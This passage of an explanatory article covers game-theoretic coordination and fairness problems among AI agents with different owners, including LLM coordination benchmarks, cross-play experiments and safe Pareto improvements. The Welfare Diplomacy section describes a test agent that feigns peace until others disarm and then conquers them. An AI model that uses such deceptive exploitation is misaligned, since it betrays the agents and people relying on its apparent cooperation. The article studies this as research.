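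Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly every type of game. Gemini reached 1.00 in five of the seven types, while GPT-5.6 scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Bach or Stravinsky, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3), a score in that range means the agents match about three quarters of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium. The smaller open-weight models varied widely, and larger ones weren't consistently better. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in Bach or Stravinsky, which with the same payoffs would mean matching about 6% of the time.

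Identical reasoning helps when both agents want the same thing, but it can be harmful when their roles differ. If both copies choose their own favourite, or both generously choose the other's, they go to different concerts. They need a rule that treats the roles differently, such as "choose what player 1 prefers". Two copies that always followed this rule would get a perfect score, but player 2 would never get its favourite.

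Coordination was harder in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models in games between two teams of two or three agents. With three actions to choose from, nearly all the models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The researchers left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 because of cost, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

### Focal points

People often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. If two strangers can win a prize by naming the same number between 1 and 100, many people will say 1, 50 or 100, although any shared number would win. Players can use a focal point to settle on an equilibrium without comparing payoffs.

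*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in earlier experiments. It measured how often two randomly chosen participants would give the same answer. When told to coordinate, the models roughly matched people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the models tended to pick central options and people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised them to the human level or above.

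More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, often argued at length and then chose the first option on the list. The list was shuffled between runs, so choosing the first option led to different answers in different runs.

A second test used the Bargaining Table, a game with a conflict of interest. Two players independently assign each of several disks on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Every complete division of the disks is an equilibrium, and giving each disk to the closer player is an obvious focal point. Aharon and colleagues matched the models' choices with recorded choices by students.

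| Model | Instruction | Student's average payoff | Model's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | None | 18.8 | 28.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | Be greedy | 15.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | None | 32.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Be greedy | 31.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Cooperate | 32.9 | 29.1 |

Without special instructions, the two models earned the same, but the students did much better with the larger one. An owner who looked only at the model's own payoff would have missed the difference. Acting greedily didn't raise either model's payoff, presumably because it led to more disputes over disks.

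Giving each disk to the nearest player avoids disputes, but it is fair only if the starting positions are fair. A player who starts near most of the valuable disks will get most of the value. Focal points in general can help agents coordinate, but they don't ensure a fair outcome. If both agents choose Bach because it comes first in the alphabet, they coordinate on the outcome agent 1 prefers.

Similar problems arise in teams of language models. One agent may expect the team to split up the work while another expects a debate. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that without a rule for choosing between such conventions, teams switch back and forth or drift from one to another. The proposed remedy is to reward agents for keeping some randomness in their choices. With enough randomness, the game has only one equilibrium. One version of the method improved results on reasoning and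 planning tasks by 4.3 percentage points on average, and another by 8.5.

When interests conflict, the only equilibrium can still be a bad one. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a strong enough reward for randomness also leaves only one equilibrium, but the agents then go to different concerts about half the time. Their average payoffs are about 1.6 and 0.7, and both would do better going to either concert together. Rewarding randomness suits teams that share a goal better than agents with different owners.

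### Welfare Diplomacy

Most of these tests involve two agents and a single choice. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test with seven agents, many rounds and free negotiation. It adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers compete for territories called supply centres. In the original game one player wins, so there is little room for all seven to cooperate. In the new version, each power earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to earn as many points as it can, whatever the others earn.

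The powers can all gain by disarming, but a disarmed power is easy to attack. In a simplified version of the game, Mukobi and colleagues prove that there are equilibria in which every power disarms in a given year and, if one breaks the agreement, the others jointly punish it. Disarming earlier is generally better for everyone, but it requires the powers to coordinate a punishment while they have few or no units.

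The game also contains a bargaining problem. On a second simplified board, two powers border a neutral supply centre that only one can have. Giving it to either power is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and each power prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the centre. The full board has similar conflicts, for example over Serbia, Bulgaria, Rumania and Greece, which lie within reach of Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy. The agents have no criterion for dividing these territories, so they must agree on a division by exchanging messages.

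Mukobi and colleagues did use a criterion to score the results. They multiplied the seven powers' points and took the seventh root, which is the Nash product with a disagreement point of zero. This score is zero if any power gets nothing, but it doesn't always favour the more equal division. With two powers, (5,2) scores 3.16 and (3,3) scores 3, because the first has a larger total.

The experiments used language models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Copies of GPT-4 playing all seven powers got the highest score, and Claude 2.0 also did better than random play, but many of the other models did not. Even the best agents were easy to exploit. The researchers added a power that behaved peacefully until the others had disarmed, then conquered their territory and disarmed in time to collect points. A single such power profited at the others' expense. The other agents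 often kept disarming and attributed peaceful motives to the attacker long after the attack had begun.

A modern version of this test could show whether stronger models settle disputes over territory, and in whose favour. Researchers would need to report each power's points to assess fairness, since the combined score can rise even when one power loses.

### Steering with payments

An outside party that cares about the result can change the incentives while the agents learn. It may not have to pay for long. Suppose a concert organiser wants both agents in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky to settle on Stravinsky, and makes two standing offers:

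- Agent 1 gets 5 if it goes to Stravinsky while agent 2 goes to Bach.
- Agent 2 gets 2 if it goes to Stravinsky while agent 1 goes to Bach.

Stravinsky is now better for each agent whatever the other does. If agent 2 goes to Bach, for example, agent 1 gets 5 at Stravinsky and 4 at Bach. If both go to Stravinsky, the organiser pays nothing, because neither agent has a reason to leave.

Now suppose both agents are no-regret learners. Each time an agent goes to Bach, it earns at least 1 less than it would have at Stravinsky, so its number of visits to Bach can't exceed its total regret. If each agent's regret over a million rounds is at most 5,000, each goes to Bach at most 5,000 times. The organiser therefore pays agent 1 at most 25,000 and agent 2 at most 10,000, a combined average of at most 0.035 per round.

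Regret typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so making a game a hundred times as long could multiply the total payment by ten but cut the average payment per round to a tenth. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Brian Hu Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that average payments can shrink to zero as the game gets longer in a wide range of games. They also prove that a fixed total budget isn't enough in general to steer the learners, however long the game lasts.

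The organiser has to observe what the agents do and know their payoffs well enough to make sufficiently large offers. If agent 1's true payoff from Bach were 6 instead of 4, an offer of 5 would no longer make Stravinsky the better choice when agent 2 goes to Bach. The payments must also count towards the rewards that the agents learn from, which requires the owners' cooperation. The guarantee covers only agents with low regret, and a partner that always plays its favourite would ignore the offers.

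With a shared signal, the organiser can also steer the agents to a fair coin toss by making its offers depend on how the coin lands. It could steer them to Bach every time at about the same cost, by offering each agent 3 for going to Bach while the other goes to Stravinsky. The payments work equally well for (4,1), (2,2) and anything in between, so the organiser still needs a criterion for choosing which outcome to pay for.

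## Agents trained separately on different criteria

Owners who don't want to leave the equilibrium to chance can train their agents on a selection criterion. This works if all the owners choose the same criterion, but if they don't, the conflict won't show up in self-play. Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents trained on different criteria meet.

### Four games and two learning methods

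The experiments used four repeated games. In a social dilemma, an agent can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner.

| Game | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin game | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric coin game | Yes | Yes |

The prisoner's dilemma and the coin game each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the coin game, each agent cooperates by taking only the coins of its own colour.

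In the asymmetric coin game, two coins appear at once. The agents can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the agent with the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The agents earn the largest total reward if they always go for the Cooperation coin. Under a criterion that also includes equality, the agent that benefits less can sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

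One of the two learning methods, LOLA, is opponent-aware and has no explicit criterion. The other is a version of tit-for-tat for games with many states. Like Clifton and Riché's agents, it learns separate policies for cooperation and punishment. Its cooperative policy maximises a chosen welfare function. During play, the agent compares its partner's rewards with what the partner would have earned by cooperating, and switches to punishment when the partner seems to be profiting from defection.

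Stastny and colleagues trained the tit-for-tat agents on either the utilitarian criterion or an inequity-averse one. The inequity-averse criterion subtracts a penalty for the gap between the agents' recent rewards, and it selects S,S if the penalty is large enough.

Scoring cross-play with a single criterion would have favoured the agents trained on that criterion. The researchers therefore scored each outcome by both criteria, from 0 for a failure to cooperate to 1 for the best possible result, and kept the higher score. B,B and S,S both score 1, and a mismatch scores 0. A fair coin toss between the concerts scores 0.9 by the utilitarian measure, because its total is 4.5 out of a possible 5.

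### Cross-play results

Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the two ordinary social dilemmas. In the two bargaining problems, their scores fell slightly when they were trained on the same criterion and sharply when they were trained on different ones.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues from March 2021, gives the tit-for-tat agents' average payoffs over 40 runs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

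| Pair | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two utilitarian agents, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Two utilitarian agents, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Two inequity-averse agents, trained together or separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One agent of each kind | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The mixed pairs got nothing, regardless of which agent had which criterion. If agent 1 is utilitarian and agent 2 is inequity-averse, each goes to its own favourite concert. If they swap criteria, each goes to the other's favourite, so they still end up apart. Neither agent punishes the other, because nobody profits from going to the wrong concert. But neither changes its behaviour, so they keep going to different concerts.

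LOLA agents had the same problem even though nobody had given them a criterion. Most pairs that trained together learned to always play Bach (the utilitarian choice), always play Stravinsky (the inequity-averse choice), or take turns (the Nash choice). Average payoffs were 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play but 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play, close to the agents' security values (1.33 and 0.67). Two owners who run the same code can therefore end up with incompatible agents.

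### Fair behaviour that looks like defection

In the asymmetric coin game, a mixed pair may do very badly or very well, depending on which agent has which criterion. The table shows the cross-play scores that Stastny and colleagues report for tit-for-tat agents. Agents marked "either" can switch between the two criteria.

| Row agent | Column agent: utilitarian | Column agent: inequity-averse | Column agent: either |
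|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian row agent and an inequity-averse column agent score 0.12, but the reverse pairing scores 0.92. Stastny and colleagues don't explain this gap or state which player the rows represent. The rules of the game may explain the gap if the row agent benefits more from the Cooperation coin.

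Suppose one agent is utilitarian and its partner is inequity-averse. The partner sometimes takes a Disagreement coin to even out the rewards. This is defection by the utilitarian criterion, because the partner gained by abandoning the Cooperation coin. The utilitarian agent punishes the partner by waiting, so that neither can collect the Cooperation coin. The partner may then treat the waiting as defection and punish it in turn. A score of 0.12 is close to the zero they would get if both punished each other perfectly.

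When the criteria are swapped, the agent that benefits less is utilitarian and never takes a Disagreement coin, although its partner would tolerate it doing so. The two therefore keep collecting Cooperation coins and come close to the utilitarian optimum. The average score of the two mixed pairings, 0.52, is not representative of either one.

A dispute over fairness can thus do more damage in a social dilemma than the difference between the criteria would suggest. The inequity-averse agent sought only an occasional extra coin, but the pair lost nearly everything. The form of punishment probably increased the loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich's original tit-for-tat method (2017) punishes by acting selfishly, whereas this version tries to minimise the partner's reward.

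### Discarded runs and other limits

An agent trained on a criterion may not follow it. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, some pairs trained on the utilitarian criterion learned to go to Stravinsky, and Stastny and colleagues discarded them. Keeping these agents would have lowered the scores of matched pairs and raised those of mixed pairs, because a "utilitarian" agent that plays Stravinsky fails to coordinate with other utilitarian agents but coordinates with inequity-averse ones. An owner could therefore announce one criterion in good faith and deploy an agent that follows another.

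The researchers also discarded LOLA runs in the asymmetric coin game if neither agent had learned to collect coins. Nearly all the remaining agents favoured equality. To compare criteria, the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian, but the difference was small and caused little extra failure. The evidence on that game therefore comes mainly from the tit-for-tat agents.

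The study covers only two criteria, which the researchers chose largely because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them. They also tuned the training settings for good results in self-play, as most developers would, but these settings may not be the best for playing with agents trained separately.

### Norm-adaptive agents

An agent that can't tell a different idea of fairness from selfishness will either punish both or ignore both. Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, one that can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. A norm in their sense specifies how each agent should act, what counts as a deviation, and how to punish it. Their version of the tit-for-tat agent works as follows:

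1. The agent starts with a set of acceptable criteria and follows one of them, chosen at random or by preference.
2. If its partner behaves unexpectedly, the agent checks whether the behaviour fits a different criterion. If it does, the agent draws a new criterion from its own set.
3. If the behaviour looks like real defection, the agent punishes it.

Checking whether a partner is using a different criterion before punishing it keeps an agent from treating a fair partner as a cheat. Drawing the new criterion at random keeps the two from repeatedly swapping criteria, which would happen if they had the same two criteria and each always switched to the one the other was using. With random draws, they match half the time, so they fail once on average before they agree. With ten shared criteria, they would fail nine times on average. Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents with many criteria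 should favour the ones their partners are likely to use.

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of criteria had none in common. In the asymmetric coin game, making one agent flexible recovered most of the lost score. The pairing that scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent could also be utilitarian, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent could also be inequity-averse. Flexibility presumably helps more in the agent that would otherwise start the punishment, because that agent can recognise the extra coins as fair and not punish them, whereas a flexible partner may be punished before it switches.

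### Robustness and exploitability

Flexible agents avoid breakdowns, but a stubborn partner can take advantage of them. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, for example, each owner could either insist on the criterion that favours its agent or accept both. In the draft by Stastny and colleagues, the agents announce before play which criteria they accept. They then follow a criterion they both accept, chosen at random if there are two. If there is none, each agent follows its own favourite.

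| | Agent 2 insists on inequity-averse | Agent 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 insists on utilitarian** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Agent 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

An agent that accepts either criterion ends up with its partner's choice whenever the partner insists. If both agents are flexible, they get the fair coin toss, but each owner could then do better by having their agent insist. The owners are therefore in a game of chicken, with the same kind of equilibrium selection problem as before.

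The stakes are lower in this new game, though. In its mixed equilibrium, each owner insists with probability 1/3, so the agents end up at different concerts only 1/9 of the time, compared with 5/9 in the original game. Their expected payoffs are 2.67 and 1.33, twice what the original mixed equilibrium gives them. In a pure coordination game, where the agents don't care which option they choose, an owner loses nothing by being flexible, so every owner should accept every option.

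Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on how well agents can do against partners with other criteria without becoming exploitable. Suppose two utilitarian agents are in equilibrium with each other, and so are two egalitarian ones. A utilitarian agent 1 then meets an egalitarian agent 2.

- An egalitarian agent 1 would get 2 from this partner. Since that pair is in equilibrium, agent 1 can't gain by acting like a utilitarian instead, so the utilitarian agent 1 gets at most 2.
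- A utilitarian agent 2 would get 1 from this partner. By the same reasoning, the egalitarian agent 2 gets at most 1.

The pair therefore gets at most (2,1), and each agent does no better than it would by adopting its partner's criterion. The pair can do better only if at least one agent is exploitable. For example, suppose agent 1 goes to Bach with a utilitarian partner but gives way to an egalitarian one. Agent 2 then gets 2 by being egalitarian and only 1 by being utilitarian, so agent 2's owner will choose an egalitarian agent, and agent 1's payoff falls from 4 to 2.

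Stastny and colleagues state that in any mixed pair, each agent gets at most the lower of its payoffs under the two criteria. Their argument supports this only when each agent follows the criterion that favours it. If the agents swap criteria, the same argument limits their payoffs only to 4 and 2, which rules out very little. The pairing that scored 0.92 in the coin game probably involves such a swap.

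At best the agents get (2,1), and they may get far less. Stastny and colleagues prove that in repeated games of this type, some agents maximise their own criterion perfectly with a partner that shares it but end up punishing a partner with a different criterion forever. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, an agent's harshest fixed action against the other is to go to its own favourite concert, so two such agents with different criteria would end up going to different concerts for the rest of the game.

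### Agreeing on a criterion in advance

If the owners can talk before they deploy their agents, they can agree on a criterion. Clifton and Riché show that such an agreement can be stable even if nobody yet knows what game the agents will play. They define a learning equilibrium as a pair of learning algorithms where neither owner could raise their agent's long-run average payoff by deploying a different one.

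In Clifton and Riché's construction, the agents divide time into blocks. In each block, an agent learns a policy that maximises the agreed welfare function and then uses it. If its partner departs from the agreed algorithm in one block, the agent spends the next learning and using a punishment policy instead. Clifton and Riché prove that two such agents are in learning equilibrium and reach a local maximum of the welfare function. The proof requires that each agent can check whether its partner is following the algorithm, that punishment leaves a deviator worse off than cooperation would, and that the agents learn both policies quickly enough.

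Like Harsanyi's imaginary chooser, owners who don't yet know which position their agents will be in have less reason to hold out for a particular criterion. This is an advantage of agreeing early that the theorem doesn't cover.

Owners who agree on a criterion must still agree on how to apply it. Two who choose the utilitarian criterion need a common scale for payoffs, and two who choose the Nash solution need the same disagreement point. Their agents may also follow the same criterion in incompatible ways. For example, two agents that take turns between the concerts both follow the Nash solution, but if one starts with Bach and the other with Stravinsky, and neither adjusts, they will never meet. Clifton and Riché acknowledge that several policies may be equally good by the agreed welfare function, and in their experiments they had to add a rule to pick one.

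Without an agreement, more intelligent agents would not necessarily solve the problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of preventing their crisis, because picking the same solution out of many is largely separate from bargaining skill. This seems right for agents that have already committed. Skill may still help agents that can communicate and adapt, for example by letting them recognise a partner's criterion sooner.

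### Safe Pareto improvements

Owners who can't agree on an outcome may still agree to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that leaves every agent at least as well off as it would have been, no matter how the original game would have turned out, so the owners can agree to it without predicting which equilibrium the agents would have chosen.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows how to establish this from assumptions about how play in different games is related. One natural assumption is that agents never use a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the partner does. Another is that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the units of the payoffs. Suppose a version of chicken pays 2*x* + 4 wherever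 the original pays *x*, and every original payoff is above −4. Under the second assumption, the drivers will do in the new version whatever they would have done in the original, and both will get more.

Checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete when the assumptions about how games are related can be arbitrary, so probably no fast method always works. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that for a broad class of natural assumptions, repeatedly combining simple inferences is enough to do this check, which gives an efficient algorithm.

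*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rest on promises others can check afterwards. If both owners can credibly reveal what their agents would have done and jointly commit to act on it, a safe improvement exists whenever some outcome is inefficient after dominated actions are removed. A mismatch in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is inefficient, so the owners could agree to replace every mismatch with a fair coin toss and leave B,B and S,S unchanged.

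The agreement is safe only if it doesn't change what the agents would have done. An agent trained with the agreement in mind would always name its favourite concert, because the worst it could then get is the coin toss. If the agents would otherwise have gone to Bach, agent 1 now gets 3 instead of 4, and its owner will regret signing.

### Token games

A token game avoids this problem by keeping the agents' incentives the same. Each agent announces a move that has no effect of its own. The owners have committed in advance to carry out a particular real action, or a lottery over actions, for each pair of announcements. The owners choose these actions and lotteries so that the announcements form a rescaled copy of the original game, with no payoff lower than before.

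Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of chicken. Each driver gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. Driver 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to Driver 1 and 0 to Driver 2, but would never do so because swerving is always better for Driver 2. If the drivers can pay each other, the total of 8 from conceding is enough to change every payoff *v* in the ordinary game to 0.5*v* + 2.5. Each driver then gets −2 instead of −9 if both dare, and the best payoff is still 5. The differences between payoffs are halved, so each driver's preferences between daring and swerving stay the same.

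Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has no such unused option. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorems imply that without payments, no token game can safely improve on it, even if the agents can promise to destroy some of their own payoff. Both B,B and S,S are Pareto-optimal, so their payoffs must stay fixed. Each agent's payoff differs between these two outcomes, so any rescaling that keeps both values fixed must leave all of that agent's payoffs unchanged.

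With payments, only agent 1's payoffs can be improved. B,B is the only outcome with the largest total, so only its payoffs must stay fixed. Agent 2 gets 1 at B,B and either 0 or 2 elsewhere. Any rescaling that keeps the 1 fixed and raises the 0 lowers the 2, and vice versa, so agent 2's payoffs can't change. Agent 1 gets its highest payoff, 4, at B,B, so its lower payoffs can all move towards 4. The best rescaling moves them halfway.

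| Announcements | Original payoffs | Payoffs with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce B | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both announce S | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Different announcements | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

If both announce Stravinsky, for example, they go to Bach and agent 1 pays agent 2 one unit. Agent 2 never gains or loses, so its owner may well ask for a share of the gains before signing.

Both agents can gain by involving an outsider. Before they play, they sell the outsider the right to any surplus and split the price equally. They then always go to Bach and use payments to give each agent what it would have received in the original game. This leaves a surplus of 0 if both announced Bach, 1 if both announced Stravinsky and 5 if they disagreed.

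An outsider who expects the mixed equilibrium would value the right at 5/9 × 5 + 2/9 × 1 = 3. If the outsider pays that much, each agent receives 1.5, and their expected payoffs rise from (1.33, 0.67) to (2.83, 2.17), for a total of 5, the most possible in the game. The agents must not commit to any strategy before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to disagree. The outsider must have no influence on play, and the agents must not draw conclusions about each other from the price. These conditions are demanding, and the scheme also requires transferable payoffs, such as money.

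Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods that don't need an outsider on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games allowed safe improvements much more often when the players could make payments, and the gains were larger. But there are often several safe improvements that favour different players, so the players have to agree on one. Payments tended to make this bargaining problem harder, because they let players shift the gains from one to the other.

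### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a partial answer to the question of which improvement to choose. They consider agents that are computer programs and can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of playing. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome, the programs renegotiate:

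1. Each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, which may depend on the other program's code.
2. If the sets overlap, a rule that both programs share picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.
3. If they don't overlap, the programs play their defaults.

Programs that name a set of outcomes don't have to guess exactly the same one. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the owners' beliefs, no owner has a reason to avoid a program that guarantees both agents at least their lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, that is 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, so two stubborn agents would get (2,1) on average instead of (0,0). They could do this by tossing a fair coin to choose a concert to attend together two thirds of the time and going to different concerts the rest of the time.

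To see why the owners would agree to this, suppose agent 1 accepts any outcome that gives agent 2 exactly 1 and agent 1 at least 2. Agent 2 can get 1 by going along with Bach, so this offer doesn't reward it for holding out. Likewise, agent 2 can accept any outcome that gives agent 1 exactly 2 and agent 2 at least 1. Only (2,1) is acceptable to both. If agent 1 offered agent 2 more than 1, it might miss the chance to get 4 from a partner that would otherwise have given in.

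The proof assumes that each owner is certain the other's program won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. It also assumes that the other program's only possible response to the additional offers is to accept some of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee can't be raised in general, because agents with sufficiently optimistic beliefs may fail to improve on it.

The guarantee may also make owners more stubborn. In the earlier game between insisting and accepting either criterion, owners had a reason to be flexible because two stubborn agents got nothing. If two stubborn agents get (2,1) instead, agent 1 gets 2 from a stubborn partner whether it insists or gives in, and agent 2 gets 1. Both do better by insisting if the partner is flexible, so neither owner has a reason to build a flexible agent. They would then get 2 and 1, less than the 2.67 and 1.33 they could expect in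 the mixed equilibrium without renegotiation. Renegotiation therefore helps agents that would have been stubborn anyway, but it can hurt those that would have been flexible to avoid getting nothing.
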